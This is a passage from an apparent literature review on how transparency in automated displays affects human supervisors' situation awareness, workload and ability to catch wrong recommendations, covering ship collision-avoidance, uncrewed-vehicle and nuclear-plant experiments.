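The knowledge scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of the questions had little to do with how the system worked. For example, the experimenters asked for the drone's normal altitude range, which the enhanced and baseline displays showed and the degraded one did not. They also asked how many "delete" options a menu contained. They didn't freeze the task during the questions, so participants could often read the answer off the screen. Zhang also suggests that the easier tasks left people more attention for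 the questions. The workload scores are similarly limited, because the displays differed significantly in reported effort and frustration but not in mental demand.

Drone operators would presumably welcome the enhanced display, but the experiment can't show how much of the benefit would remain if the display explained more without doing any extra work.

The boundary is hard to draw, since showing people the result of a calculation always saves them from doing it themselves. A reasonable test is whether the machine would have to calculate the result even if nobody saw it. The self-steering ship has to estimate collision risks to choose a turn, so marking the dangerous ship in red discloses something the computer has already worked out. The drone measured the distance between two points on the map only because the operator had to report it, so the measuring tool took over part of the operator's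 job. To test transparency alone, the researchers could have put the measuring tools on all three displays and varied only what participants could see of the system's own calculations, such as how it ranked the alarms.

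## Experiments in ship collision avoidance

Researchers can add or remove layers on a self-steering ship's display without changing how much of the work the machine does, which was not true of the surveillance drone. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues did this with 34 navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), the most direct test of displays divided by processing stage.

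### Thirty-four navigators

The navigators interpreted the displays of a collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The situations had two levels of complexity and the displays had four levels of transparency. Each of the eight combinations had two situations if the researchers spread them evenly.

When van de Merwe and colleagues prepared the situations, they used "complex" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that something limited the room for avoiding a collision. In one complex encounter, the ship is overtaking another vessel and has obstacles on both sides. In another, a buoy restricts the manoeuvres available in a crossing. They varied the amount of traffic separately, so a crowded screen with open water around the ship could still count as simple. Assuming the experiment kept this definition, its results apply to encounters with limited room to manoeuvre,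 but not necessarily to those with heavy traffic.

The four transparency levels varied both the amount and the type of information. They drew on the system's decisions and planned actions, its reasoning, and its input parameters, which correspond roughly to the decision, analysis and acquisition layers. The four levels are not simply the three published displays plus a further step in the same sequence, because displays can also differ in type. For example, one display might add the reasoning to the planned turn, while another adds the input data.

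### Better awareness, slower reading

Situation awareness improved with greater transparency, and mental workload did not increase. The dissertation that includes the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, likewise reports effects on awareness and task performance but none on workload.

The workload measure did detect an increase in workload in complex traffic, which gives some confidence in the finding of no difference between displays. But even if all 34 navigators used every display, a simple comparison of two displays would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and could easily miss a smaller one. The most likely explanation for the finding is that the effort of reading the extra information roughly offset the effort saved on guesswork.

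Complex traffic generally lowered navigators' awareness, whichever display they had. The exception was level 2 awareness, or understanding, where transparency offset the effect of complexity and navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in difficult encounters.

This makes sense because navigators mainly need explanations for unusual maneuvers. In open water, a ship that meets another head-on turns to starboard, and any navigator knows why. If a shoal or a buoy blocks that turn, the computer may slow the ship instead, or turn it less than usual. The planned track then looks odd, and the navigator has to guess the reason unless the display shows it.

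The level 2 result is less impressive in one respect, because if the questions ask about the system's reasoning, people who can see that reasoning have an advantage over people who must infer it. Part of the improvement therefore shows only that the navigators read the display correctly, and a navigator can repeat the computer's reasons accurately without noticing that one of them is wrong. Correct reading is still worth establishing, since participants in Zou and Borst's study misread several of its route-planner displays.

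Navigators took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning, even though a display can show both without it. They may have been comparing the plan with the reasons for it, as a supervisor should, or searching a fuller screen for the same few items, and comprehension time can't distinguish between the two.

Van de Merwe and colleagues caution developers about applying transparency to time-critical tasks. At 15 knots, a ship covers about 230 metres in 30 seconds, which matters little in open sea but could be decisive in a harbour entrance. The result is a reason to let the supervisor call up the analysis layer instead of displaying it permanently, although supervisors who don't realise they need it would then lose some of its benefit.

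### What the navigators did not have to do

The navigators had to interpret the system but never had to decide whether to take control, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with better awareness intervene at the right moment, or at all.

The experiment also did not test whether participants could notice when the system was wrong. If the computer detects everything, the acquisition layer has little chance to help. An experiment without system errors therefore favours the analysis layer, which helps people understand a correct plan, over the acquisition layer, which helps them reject an incorrect one.

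The navigators also did not supervise moving traffic. In a real encounter, a supervisor can watch whether the other ship responds as predicted, and the display may change while they are reading it. Seeing the ship move should make supervision easier in some ways, because its movements reveal its intentions. But a real supervisor also has to keep checking, often through hours in which nothing happens, and navigators studying 16 situations in a row have no chance to become bored in that way.

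### Layers designed for situation awareness

Madsen and colleagues, including van de Merwe, tested nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator, under conditions closer to those on a working bridge. Their transparency layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of the ship's operation. The team used SAGAT to measure participants' situation awareness and also measured their satisfaction with the layers.

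The layers did not improve awareness at every one of the three levels, and participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 (projection). Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

In slides from a talk that seems to cover the same work, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen (2024) lists better performance with transparency layers and improved level 3 awareness, and calls the system's projection the most important information. He also lists refraining from intervention "when necessary". This probably means that people held back when they should have stepped in, which would be a serious problem for a supervisor.

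In one example from the talk, a ship gives way to a vessel on its port side. In another, a ship speeds up to pass ahead of a vessel to starboard. Both manoeuvres are roughly the opposite of the usual rule under the collision regulations for an ordinary crossing between two motor vessels. A ship should normally hold its course and speed if the other vessel is to port, and keep clear and avoid crossing ahead if it is to starboard. A supervisor should therefore at least ask the reason for either plan.

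The preference for projections fits reasonably well with the decision-first ship displays, which show the planned track first, although that track does not include the computer's prediction of what the other ship will do. Preference is also weak evidence, because people may prefer the layer that makes them most comfortable doing nothing.

We can only guess at why participants were passive. A simulation that shows both ships passing safely may make the outcome look settled, so that stepping in feels like interfering. Being in a simulator may also encourage passivity. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in automation, yet many continued to rely on compromised systems in the first simulations, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned what it showed. If the same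 thing happened in Madsen and colleagues' experiments, people might be more active on a real ship, where nobody has arranged the situation.

The benefit to awareness stood out at level 2 (understanding) in the experiment that displayed reasons and at level 3 (prediction) in the one that displayed predictions. This difference isn't surprising, since each benefit matches the type of information displayed.

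### Officers who could decline the plan

Jose and colleagues asked their four deck officers to watch videos of moving traffic, which they could pause and rewind, and to accept or decline the manoeuvre the system proposed. Each proposal came with explanations of why the system chose it over the original route and over one alternative, such as a turn to port.

The software constructs these explanations from the planner's costs. For each cost, it calculates

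*saving = cost of the alternative − cost of the proposed route*

and picks the largest saving. It then converts this into something a navigator would recognise and inserts it into a prepared sentence. If the largest saving is in collision risk, for example, the sentence compares the closest points of approach, so the officer might learn that the proposed turn passes at 1.0 nautical mile and the alternative at 0.6.

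This keeps the explanation short but makes it one-sided. The software considers only costs on which the proposed route does better, so the officer never learns the alternative's advantages. The proposed route has the lowest total cost, but the alternative may be much closer to the original course or need a smaller change of speed, which would matter to an officer who gives those factors more weight than the planner does. An explanation of this kind could improve understanding and still push people towards accepting the proposed route, so it is worth testing with some bad proposals.

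The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. All four accepted the manoeuvre in both single-vessel encounters, and one declined it in an encounter with two crossing vessels. In an encounter with two ships approaching head-on, three declined and one accepted. The three who declined wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision regulations. One participant named this encounter as one where seeing the alternative had made the proposal easier to accept.

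The officers who refused saw that they could make a radio call, which the system could not do. They may have understood the system's reasons and still preferred their own plan, so the three refusals should not be counted as a failure of the explanations. The other vessels in this simulation always kept to a straight line, so we can't tell whether the radio call would have worked.

The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system's reasoning, but were less sure that they contained enough information to make a decision. Some of what they lacked was ordinary equipment, such as an electronic chart, radar plotting tools or a camera view. Three of the four also wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre for comparison themselves. That seems sensible, since officers would usually need a comparison with the manoeuvre they already have in mind to settle their doubts. Jose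 and colleagues add that the favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty.

### An aid that is sometimes wrong

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave participants advice that was sometimes wrong. Their task was much simpler than those the Norwegian teams used, and their participants were psychology students working online on their own computers.

In the first experiment, 72 students each steered a ship through 40 encounters with one other vessel. After 16 seconds, an automated aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose whether to stay on course or turn 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. They could not change speed. They received a score after each encounter.

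The aid gave each possible turn a penalty and recommended the one with the lower total:

*penalty = loss of safety + loss of efficiency + breach of the rules*

Each part ranged from 0 to 1. Safety depended on how far apart the ships would pass, and efficiency on how far the ship strayed from its original heading. The third part favoured turning right. This usually takes a ship behind the other vessel, which is where the students had learned it should pass. Of the 32 recommendations to turn, 28 were correct.

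Before they started, the students learned from the instructions which three factors the aid considered, but not the formula. The screen showed nothing about the aid's reasoning, so the instructions provided all the transparency. Lyons suggested that people could learn a machine's principles through training, and this experiment comes close to testing his idea.

When the aid was correct, students followed 82% of its recommendations to turn right and 61% of its recommendations to turn left, although turning left went against the rule they had learned. Pharmer and colleagues regard the 61% as an improvement over an earlier version of the task, in which students followed only 48% of left-turn recommendations. They attribute the improvement to students knowing that the aid had taken the rule into account and therefore assuming there was a good reason to override it.

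That account of how people think is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Every group received the explanation, so its effect can only be judged by comparison with the earlier study, which used a different formula for the aid as well as different instructions. Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021) also mention new incentives in *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid*, a shorter report of the same experiment. Students who earn points for following the rules may behave differently whether or not anyone explains the aid.

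The baseline is also uncertain. Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier rate for left turns as 48% in one place and 63% in another. The new rate of 61% is an improvement only if the earlier rate was 48%. The two figures may come from different experiments, since the earlier study, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), reported two. But the aid in the second experiment already took the rules into account, which does not fit the claim that this feature was new.

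The effect on safety is also unclear. Students who followed correct advice passed the other ship at an average of 61 pixels on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at 32, so correct advice was worth following. As evidence that safety had improved since the earlier study, Pharmer and colleagues first cite larger passing distances among students who rejected the advice. Greater compliance can't explain this increase, because students did not comply in these cases. Later in the same paper, they treat the passing distances in the two studies as equivalent and conclude that safety did not improve, which is the more cautious conclusion.

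### Showing the aid's confidence

The second experiment had a proper comparison group. Fifty-six students did nearly the same task, and all learned about the three factors beforehand. Half also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, shown as a percentage next to it. The aid was less reliable this time, with 24 correct recommendations out of 32. It made its mistakes on the harder encounters, where turning left or right would lead to similar passing distances.

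| Encounter | Number | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were correct | Recommendations that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The confidence figures made no detectable difference. Students who saw them followed 75% of the recommendations to turn, compared with 72% for students who did not. Passing distances and trust ratings were also similar. With 28 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. However, a Bayesian analysis suggests that the compliance data are about three times as likely if the figures had no effect as if they had one.

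Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) had already reported in *When Transparency Fails* that showing the aid's confidence did not increase compliance or improve safety. The 2025 paper extends the analysis of that experiment, so the two papers should count as one result.

The table suggests some reasons for the failure. The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points between easy and hard encounters, but its stated confidence varied by at most 15 points. On easy encounters it was always right, yet its stated confidence was only about 78%. A student who took that number literally would have trusted the aid too little on easy encounters and slightly too much on hard ones.

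Even an accurate confidence percentage would have been of limited use here. The aid was right more often than wrong at every level of difficulty, so someone with no opinion of their own should have accepted every recommendation. Confidence information helps only people who can combine it with their own judgement, such as someone who knows the aid is unsure and can see that the other ship is pulling ahead.

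The students also seem to have recognised the hard encounters without help. Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely more on the aid when a problem was hard, but the students relied on it less. The researchers attribute this to the feedback, from which students learned that the aid made mistakes on such problems. If so, the students had already worked out what the percentage showed.

This is a narrow test of transparency because a confidence figure shows the user how far to trust a recommendation, but not what the aid has detected, how it assesses the risk or why it recommends one turn over the other. Pharmer and colleagues suggest trying displays of the predicted outcome, or a simple comparison of the passing distances for each turn, which would belong to the decision layer on the self-steering ship. They also note that experts might use transparency differently from students who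 have just learned the rules.

### Understanding a plan and judging it

Pharmer and colleagues did not calculate how well students told good advice from bad, but their averages allow a rough estimate of d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell the difference.

| Group | Correct recommendations followed | Incorrect recommendations followed | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 72% | 68% | 0.12 |
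| Second experiment, no confidence shown | 74.5% | 51.3% | 0.63 |
| Second experiment, confidence shown | 76.2% | 60.6% | 0.44 |

In the first experiment, students who knew what the aid considered could barely distinguish its good advice from its bad advice. In the second, those who saw its confidence did slightly worse than those who didn't see it, although the difference could easily be due to chance. These estimates are crude because they use group averages instead of each person's decisions, and because the first experiment had only four wrong recommendations.

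In the second experiment, students who followed wrong recommendations passed the other ship at a distance of about 57 pixels, while those who rejected them passed at only 21. The advice may have been wrong mainly because it was inefficient or broke the rules, in which case rejecting it could still bring the ships closer together. Otherwise the figures are hard to explain. Either way, catching the aid's mistakes did not clearly lead to safer passes, so the task is a poor guide to whether people could learn to catch them.

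We can't calculate a d′ for the 34 navigators because they did not accept or reject anything. Their better awareness does not conflict with the students' unchanged compliance, since these are different outcomes, measured with different people, information and tasks. The navigators could have used a correct understanding of the system to follow good plans more readily, reject bad ones more often, or watch with a better idea of what was happening.

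A supervisor who understands a plan must take at least two more steps to use it well. They must compare the computer's picture with something else, such as the radar echoes or their own experience, and then be willing to act on any difference. Jose and colleagues' officers did both when they chose a radio call over a lawful plan. Madsen and colleagues' participants may have failed at the second step, since they were passive while using displays meant to improve their awareness.

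Trust does not fully explain how often people followed the aid either. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, students' trust ratings correlated at 0.45 with how often they followed it, so trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation. The correlations in the second experiment were higher, at 0.59 and 0.67, but still left more than half of the variation unexplained. Asking supervisors whether they trust a ship's computer will therefore not reveal much about how they will respond when it proposes a turn.

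A navigator could correctly explain why the computer proposes a 12-degree turn to starboard without knowing that it has missed a small boat on that side. An experiment testing which transparency layers help a supervisor reject such a turn must leave the boat off the display some of the time and give the supervisor the authority to reject the turn.

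## Judging a system's recommendations

Researchers who study uncrewed vehicles usually have the operator judge a system's recommendations about which vehicle to send on a mission, some of which are wrong. The operator accepts each one or picks the alternative. One option is better than the other, so the experimenter can score every decision as right or wrong.

### What the operator sees

A group at the University of Western Australia has run a long series of experiments using one version of this task. The operator sees a map with a search area and two vehicles. Each vehicle has three numbers: the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it would use. Lower is better for all three, and percentages show how much each one counts on this mission. Four symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic. A symbol changes one of a vehicle's numbers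 by a stated amount, but only if it is on that vehicle's path. An aid called the "Recommender" does these calculations and proposes a vehicle.

Suppose time counts for 80% of a mission and the vehicles are otherwise equal. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 25, but traffic on vehicle 1's path adds 8 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. The Recommender does not account for the traffic and proposes vehicle 1. The table shows how the operator could catch the error at each transparency level.

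| Level | What is on the screen | How to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The proposal, and a table with taller rows for the numbers that count for more | Work out both times from the map |
| Medium | Also bars with the Recommender's final figures, 20 and 25 | Work out the times and notice that one bar should read 28 |
| High | Also the symbols and amounts that went into each bar | Notice that the traffic symbol is on the map but not above vehicle 1's bar |

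In principle, the high level makes the error much easier to find, because comparing symbols is quicker than doing arithmetic. The group equates it with SAT level 3 because it projects how conditions will affect each vehicle. In terms of processing stages, though, it mostly adds the list of conditions the Recommender took into account. The missing traffic symbol is much like the missing green circle on the self-steering ship's display.

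### Reasons and uncertainty

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known early experiment, which used a different version of the task. Each participant had eight missions with each of three displays. In each mission, a software agent proposed a plan and a backup. In three of every eight missions, the first plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

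In the displays Bhaskara describes, the low level showed only the plan. The medium level added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The high level also listed the agent's uncertainties in words and showed them by making parts of the graphic see-through.

| | Low | Medium (reasons) | High (reasons and uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
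| Correct proposals accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Incorrect proposals rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The d′ figures are rough estimates from the group averages. Showing reasons helped people judge both correct and incorrect proposals. Showing uncertainty raised correct rejections by 14 points but barely changed how often people accepted correct proposals, so people had not simply become more suspicious.

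This improvement came without any measurable difference in response time or workload between the three transparency levels. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more at the high level than at the low one, even though they rejected more of its bad plans. This pattern is consistent with well-founded trust. Their trust in the agent's analysis of information did not change.

The errors in this experiment may have been easier to catch than errors elsewhere, because the reasons on the screen were always accurate and participants only had to notice what was left out. They could also check each plan against intelligence messages they received before the mission. The rejection figures are less precise than they look, because each person saw only three bad plans per display.

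Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, tested a similar series of displays in a base-defense task. They confirmed that with higher transparency, people performed better and their trust more closely matched the agent's reliability, without a significant rise in workload. But participants took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

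The displays that helped people most were sometimes rated the least usable. In an early report by Stowers's team, which gave no significance tests, participants accepted more correct plans with the display that included uncertainty than with any other, but rated it the least usable. Bhaskara also describes a convoy experiment by Wright and co-workers, in which people accepted fewer bad route changes when an agent gave its reasons. The improvement disappeared when the display also showed the age of the report behind the recommendation. The display with the reasons alone was the most effective, but it again got the lowest usability ratings.

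Later work suggests that showing uncertainty is less useful than it had seemed, at least when the display reduces it to a level of confidence. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment with 131 students, about half of whom saw each of the Recommender's proposals labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned beforehand that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Confidence information made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The students did pay attention to it, but when confidence was low they rejected more good proposals as well as more bad ones. Students in a study by Pharmer and colleagues also gained nothing from seeing a confidence percentage for advice on steering a ship.

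Mercado and colleagues' display showed what was uncertain, so the operator knew what to check. A confidence level doesn't show this, but it can still be useful if it is sometimes very low. The 2024 paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less likely to follow bad advice, but many of them made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was right.

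### Risk, reliability and time

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), the Western Australian group and its colleagues then attached more money to some decisions than to others. Participants could pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. When more money was at stake, they checked more often, rejected more bad advice and reported a higher workload.

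Higher transparency did not make participants' decisions more accurate, but they used the calculator less. This could be a gain, since they did equally well with less checking, but it is less reassuring if the aid's explanation replaced an independent check, because the explanation may contain the same mistake as the advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and co-workers, higher transparency led people to reject fewer bad proposals and to tell good from bad less well, according to the 2024 paper on confidence.

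How often the aid is right also affects how carefully people check it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable, with medium or high transparency. Participants had to judge whether the aid's figures were accurate, and accepting the aid's advice counted as correct only if they also judged the figures correctly.

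| | Medium transparency | High transparency | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 88% | 94% | 0.7 |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 0.8 |
| Workload (0–100) | 57.6 | 53.0 | 0.3 |

Trust did not differ between the medium- and high-transparency displays. The gain in correct acceptances came mostly from people with the less reliable aid. With medium transparency, they made about one standard deviation fewer correct acceptances than people with the more reliable aid. With high transparency, this gap nearly disappeared, presumably because seeing which conditions the aid had counted let people judge each proposal on its merits instead of by the aid's record.

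High transparency gave no such protection against the rare mistakes of a good aid. People with the high-transparency display rejected 76% of bad proposals from the 65% aid but only 65% from the 90% aid, about the same as the 67% rejected with the medium display and the 90% aid. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the extra information less closely when the aid was usually right. That fits the automation conundrum, but the evidence here is fairly weak. The four groups' rejection rates did not differ significantly in the main analysis, and each person with the better aid saw at most 12 missions with any errors.

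*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which higher transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. Telling some participants to check more carefully whenever their trust seemed inappropriate did not improve their accuracy.

Transparency does not make up for a lack of time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), people had either 25 or 12 seconds per decision, and those with 12 seconds were less accurate and reported more workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the loss from time pressure. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result when participants also had a second task to do by hand. A ship's supervisor who has two minutes to judge a turn may still be better off with the fuller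 display, but will probably judge worse than one who has ten.

### Evidence without a proposal

All of these experiments showed the aid's reasoning together with its advice. People may examine the evidence less closely when they already have an answer. If so, designers might do better to show the evidence without the answer. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, predicting that additional information could help more when people had no recommendation.

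In one experiment, 142 students in three groups saw no additional information, the medium display or the high display. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. In stage terms, the experiment showed the results of information analysis both with and without a decision. This avoids the main weakness of a cumulative design, in which nobody sees the analysis alone.

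The system recommended the right vehicle in 82.5% of missions. Its figures contained an error whenever it recommended the wrong one, but they also contained harmless errors in some missions where the recommendation was right. This stopped students from rejecting the advice as soon as they found a mistake. After each choice, the two groups with additional information had three seconds to say whether the figures were accurate.

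Recommendations clearly helped. Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without, a large effect by the usual standards, and made correct decisions about a second faster. The results for additional information were more complicated:

- **With a recommendation**, students who had additional information were right 91% of the time. This was about half a standard deviation, or roughly five percentage points, better than students who had the recommendation alone.
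- **Without a recommendation**, students who had additional information were right 86% of the time, which was not significantly better than having neither.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between medium and high information in either case. Evidence alone therefore helped these students less than evidence with a proposed decision.

Gegoff and colleagues conclude that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation, but their data don't establish this. The benefit was significant with a recommendation and non-significant without one, which doesn't show that the two benefits differ, and a direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.28). It is safer to conclude that the experiment doesn't support the original idea that people use evidence better when they aren't given an answer.

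There was also limited room for improvement. The students had chosen correctly in 86% of their practice missions without help, so they were already slightly better than the system. A decision aid is supposed to help people do better than either they or the system would alone, and the students did so when given both evidence and advice, reaching 91%.

The students seemed to examine the figures slightly more closely without a recommendation. They correctly judged whether the figures were accurate in 94% of missions, compared with 93% when they had a recommendation. This difference is statistically significant, but one percentage point would hardly justify hiding the system's recommendation.

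The speed and workload results depended more on the design of the display than on the amount of information:

| Additional information | Time for a correct decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| Medium | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| High | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

The high display showed more information than the medium one, but students used it about four seconds faster and found it less work. They also trusted it more, although both displays scored below the middle of the trust scale. Gegoff and colleagues attribute these results to its simple symbols. The medium display gave only final figures, so a student who wanted to check them had to redo the calculation. Comparing either group with the one given no information is less fair, because only the medium and high groups had to judge whether the figures were accurate, and they probably did much of this before choosing a vehicle.

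These results are a modest argument against hiding a ship's planned turn so that the supervisor has to study the risk estimates. They are also a reason for caution about showing only a solution, as air traffic controllers preferred in the ARTIMATION project, since students who saw only a recommendation made more mistakes. But controllers are experts with other tools, so they may lose less without an explanation.

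### Letting operators choose

A designer who worries about clutter could let the operator choose the transparency level. Tatasciore and colleagues expected this to improve accuracy as well, reasoning that people who ask for information are more likely to read it properly. They compared always-low transparency, always-high transparency, and a free choice on each mission. The Recommender was right 80% of the time.

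In the first experiment, 73 students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then, in the free-choice part, picked a transparency level. They picked high transparency on 39% of missions. They had rated these missions as harder than the others (an average of 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9), but they did not pick high transparency significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. In the second experiment, 88 students could click to open the extra information at any time during a mission, and did so on 43% of missions.

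Students varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, 12 never chose high transparency and 4 always did; in the second, 21 never did and 12 always did. The researchers had designed the extra information to appear quickly and fit easily on the screen, so declining it did not make the display faster or tidier. Students seem to have avoided it mainly because it gave them more to read.

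Letting students choose the transparency level did not improve accuracy over either fixed level in either experiment. In the first, it also raised workload, perhaps because they had the added task of deciding what to look at. This doesn't prove that the students chose badly. Because they picked high transparency for harder missions, comparing their results on missions with and without it would be misleading. Tatasciore and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people requested details on 68% of trials. Those people were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information, and they decided faster.

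The likely weakness of free choice is that people choose by how hard the mission looks, even though the advice can also be wrong on an easy mission. If the Recommender overlooks a condition, an operator who finds the mission easy has no reason to open the display that would reveal it. The decision-first ship displays have the same weakness if the supervisor has to ask for the lower layers.

### Where the accuracy gain comes from

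Fixed high transparency did not significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad in either experiment, although it did shorten decisions in the second. Tatasciore and colleagues had repeatedly found an improvement before, so they pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. Across all six, people with high transparency were better at telling good advice from bad (higher d′), decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more.

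The second experiment fits this pattern better than its significance test suggests. That test, for any difference among the three arrangements, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The pooled analysis compared only high with low transparency, and its confidence interval for the same experiment excluded zero. Practice also seems to matter. The displays made no difference to d′ among students on their first block of missions, but among those on their last, d′ was 0.6 standard deviations higher with high transparency than with low.

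The first experiment is harder to reconcile with the pooled results. It had enough participants to detect an effect of the size the group had found before. However, it let participants study the conditions before any advice appeared, which may have reduced their need for the display. It also mixed low and high transparency from one mission to the next, so participants may not have developed a good way of using either. Both explanations are reasonable, but Tatasciore and colleagues thought of them after seeing the results.

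The pooled gain also has a limit that matters a great deal for safety. It came from accepting more correct proposals, while the rate of rejecting incorrect ones did not significantly change. Suppose an aid makes 100 proposals and 80 are right. In the first experiment, students accepted 88% of correct proposals with low transparency and 92% with high. If they accept 30% of incorrect ones either way, the results are:

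| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 70.4 of 80 | 73.6 of 80 |
| Incorrect proposals accepted | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 84.4 of 100 | 87.6 of 100 |
| d′ | 1.70 | 1.93 |
| c (negative means leaning towards agreement) | −0.33 | −0.44 |

The three extra acceptances in the table, all of good proposals, explain why the group's pooled data show both better judgement and a stronger bias towards agreeing with the aid. The improvement in judgement is real, because people who had only become more inclined to agree would have accepted more bad proposals too. If the proposals are turns for a ship, the supervisor wrongly overrules the computer less often but still lets through six bad turns.

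The pool also seems to leave out some less favourable results. High transparency raised d′ in all four earlier experiments it contains, so the pool can't include the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and co-workers, in which people became worse at telling good advice from bad. There may be good reasons for this, such as differences in the task, but the pooled figures describe only one group's version of the task, not all experiments on uncrewed vehicles. A broader meta-analysis by Sargent and co-workers, which Pharmer and colleagues summarise, found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed, and made people depend more on the automation.

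The study by Mercado and colleagues remains the exception. Its participants rejected many more bad plans as transparency increased, possibly because the agent was wrong more often than most of the later aids, which gave people more reason to stay alert. The errors also differed in kind. Mercado's participants had received a message that contradicted the plan, whereas the Western Australian students had to notice a wrong number or a missing symbol. An undetected boat is more like the missing symbol, and higher transparency has not reliably helped people catch that kind of error.

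## Supervising and monitoring a system that acts

An operator who receives a recommendation has to respond before anything happens. A system that acts by itself needs no response, so the supervisor has to decide when to check it, usually while also watching the ship, plant or aircraft it controls. The supervisor learns more from each check when the display is more transparent, but the display is also one more thing to watch.

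### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant.

In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual components. An interlock, for example, may keep a valve shut until the pressure is safe, and a controller may hold a water level steady. The transparent displays showed this activity next to the relevant component. Crews also had dedicated displays for following controllers and automatic programs in detail, and received verbal messages about what the automation was doing.

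In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and took the plant through a cold start-up while the operators watched, ready to intervene. The transparent version added two separate displays showing which part of the sequence was running, any alerts, and the automation's past and upcoming actions. Without these displays, operators had to work out the state of the plant from its ordinary readings.

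The table follows the account by van de Merwe and colleagues, who included all three experiments in their 2022 review.

| Effect of transparency on | Experiments 1 and 2 (components) | Experiment 3 (whole procedures) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to faults and upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Checking system information | Better | Less checking |
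| Achieving the goal, such as completing a start-up | Better | No difference |
| Perceived complexity of the task | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Self-ratings rose only in Experiment 2 | No difference on a measure of how well operators followed the process |

The awareness results for the first two experiments suggest that the kind of information matters. In Experiment 1, the automation's feedback identified which equipment had failed but not why, and operators' ratings of their own awareness did not change. In Experiment 2, operators rated their awareness higher when verbal messages gave both the failure and the reason for it than when they received only the failure or no messages. These SART ratings are a poor guide to what people know, so the faster responses and better detection are more convincing.

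The third experiment is probably the most relevant to future control rooms. Skraaning and colleagues describe American work on computer-based procedures that could automate tasks such as tracking the current step and checking that the operator has the right component. The industry hopes automation will cut the cost of running its plants.

### Three explanations for the third result

In the third experiment, the automation did more than in the first two, the operators did less by hand, and the additional information was on separate displays. Any of these changes could have removed the benefit.

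Skraaning and Jamieson emphasise the type of automation. They see transparency as a remedy for automation that influences components without the operator noticing, but advise caution about extending it to automation that acts more like an independent agent. A plausible reason is that an operator may not know that an interlock is holding a valve shut, but already knows the procedure for a standard start-up, so a display of its steps may reveal little.

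This explains why the displays did not help, but not why operators noticed fewer deviations when they had them. Redundant information should be harmless if people ignore it.

Divided attention explains the harm more easily. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may not have had the capacity to watch both the plant and the automation. While operators read the automation's list of actions, they are not watching the plant's readings. They did not report a higher workload, but shifting attention between screens may not feel like harder work.

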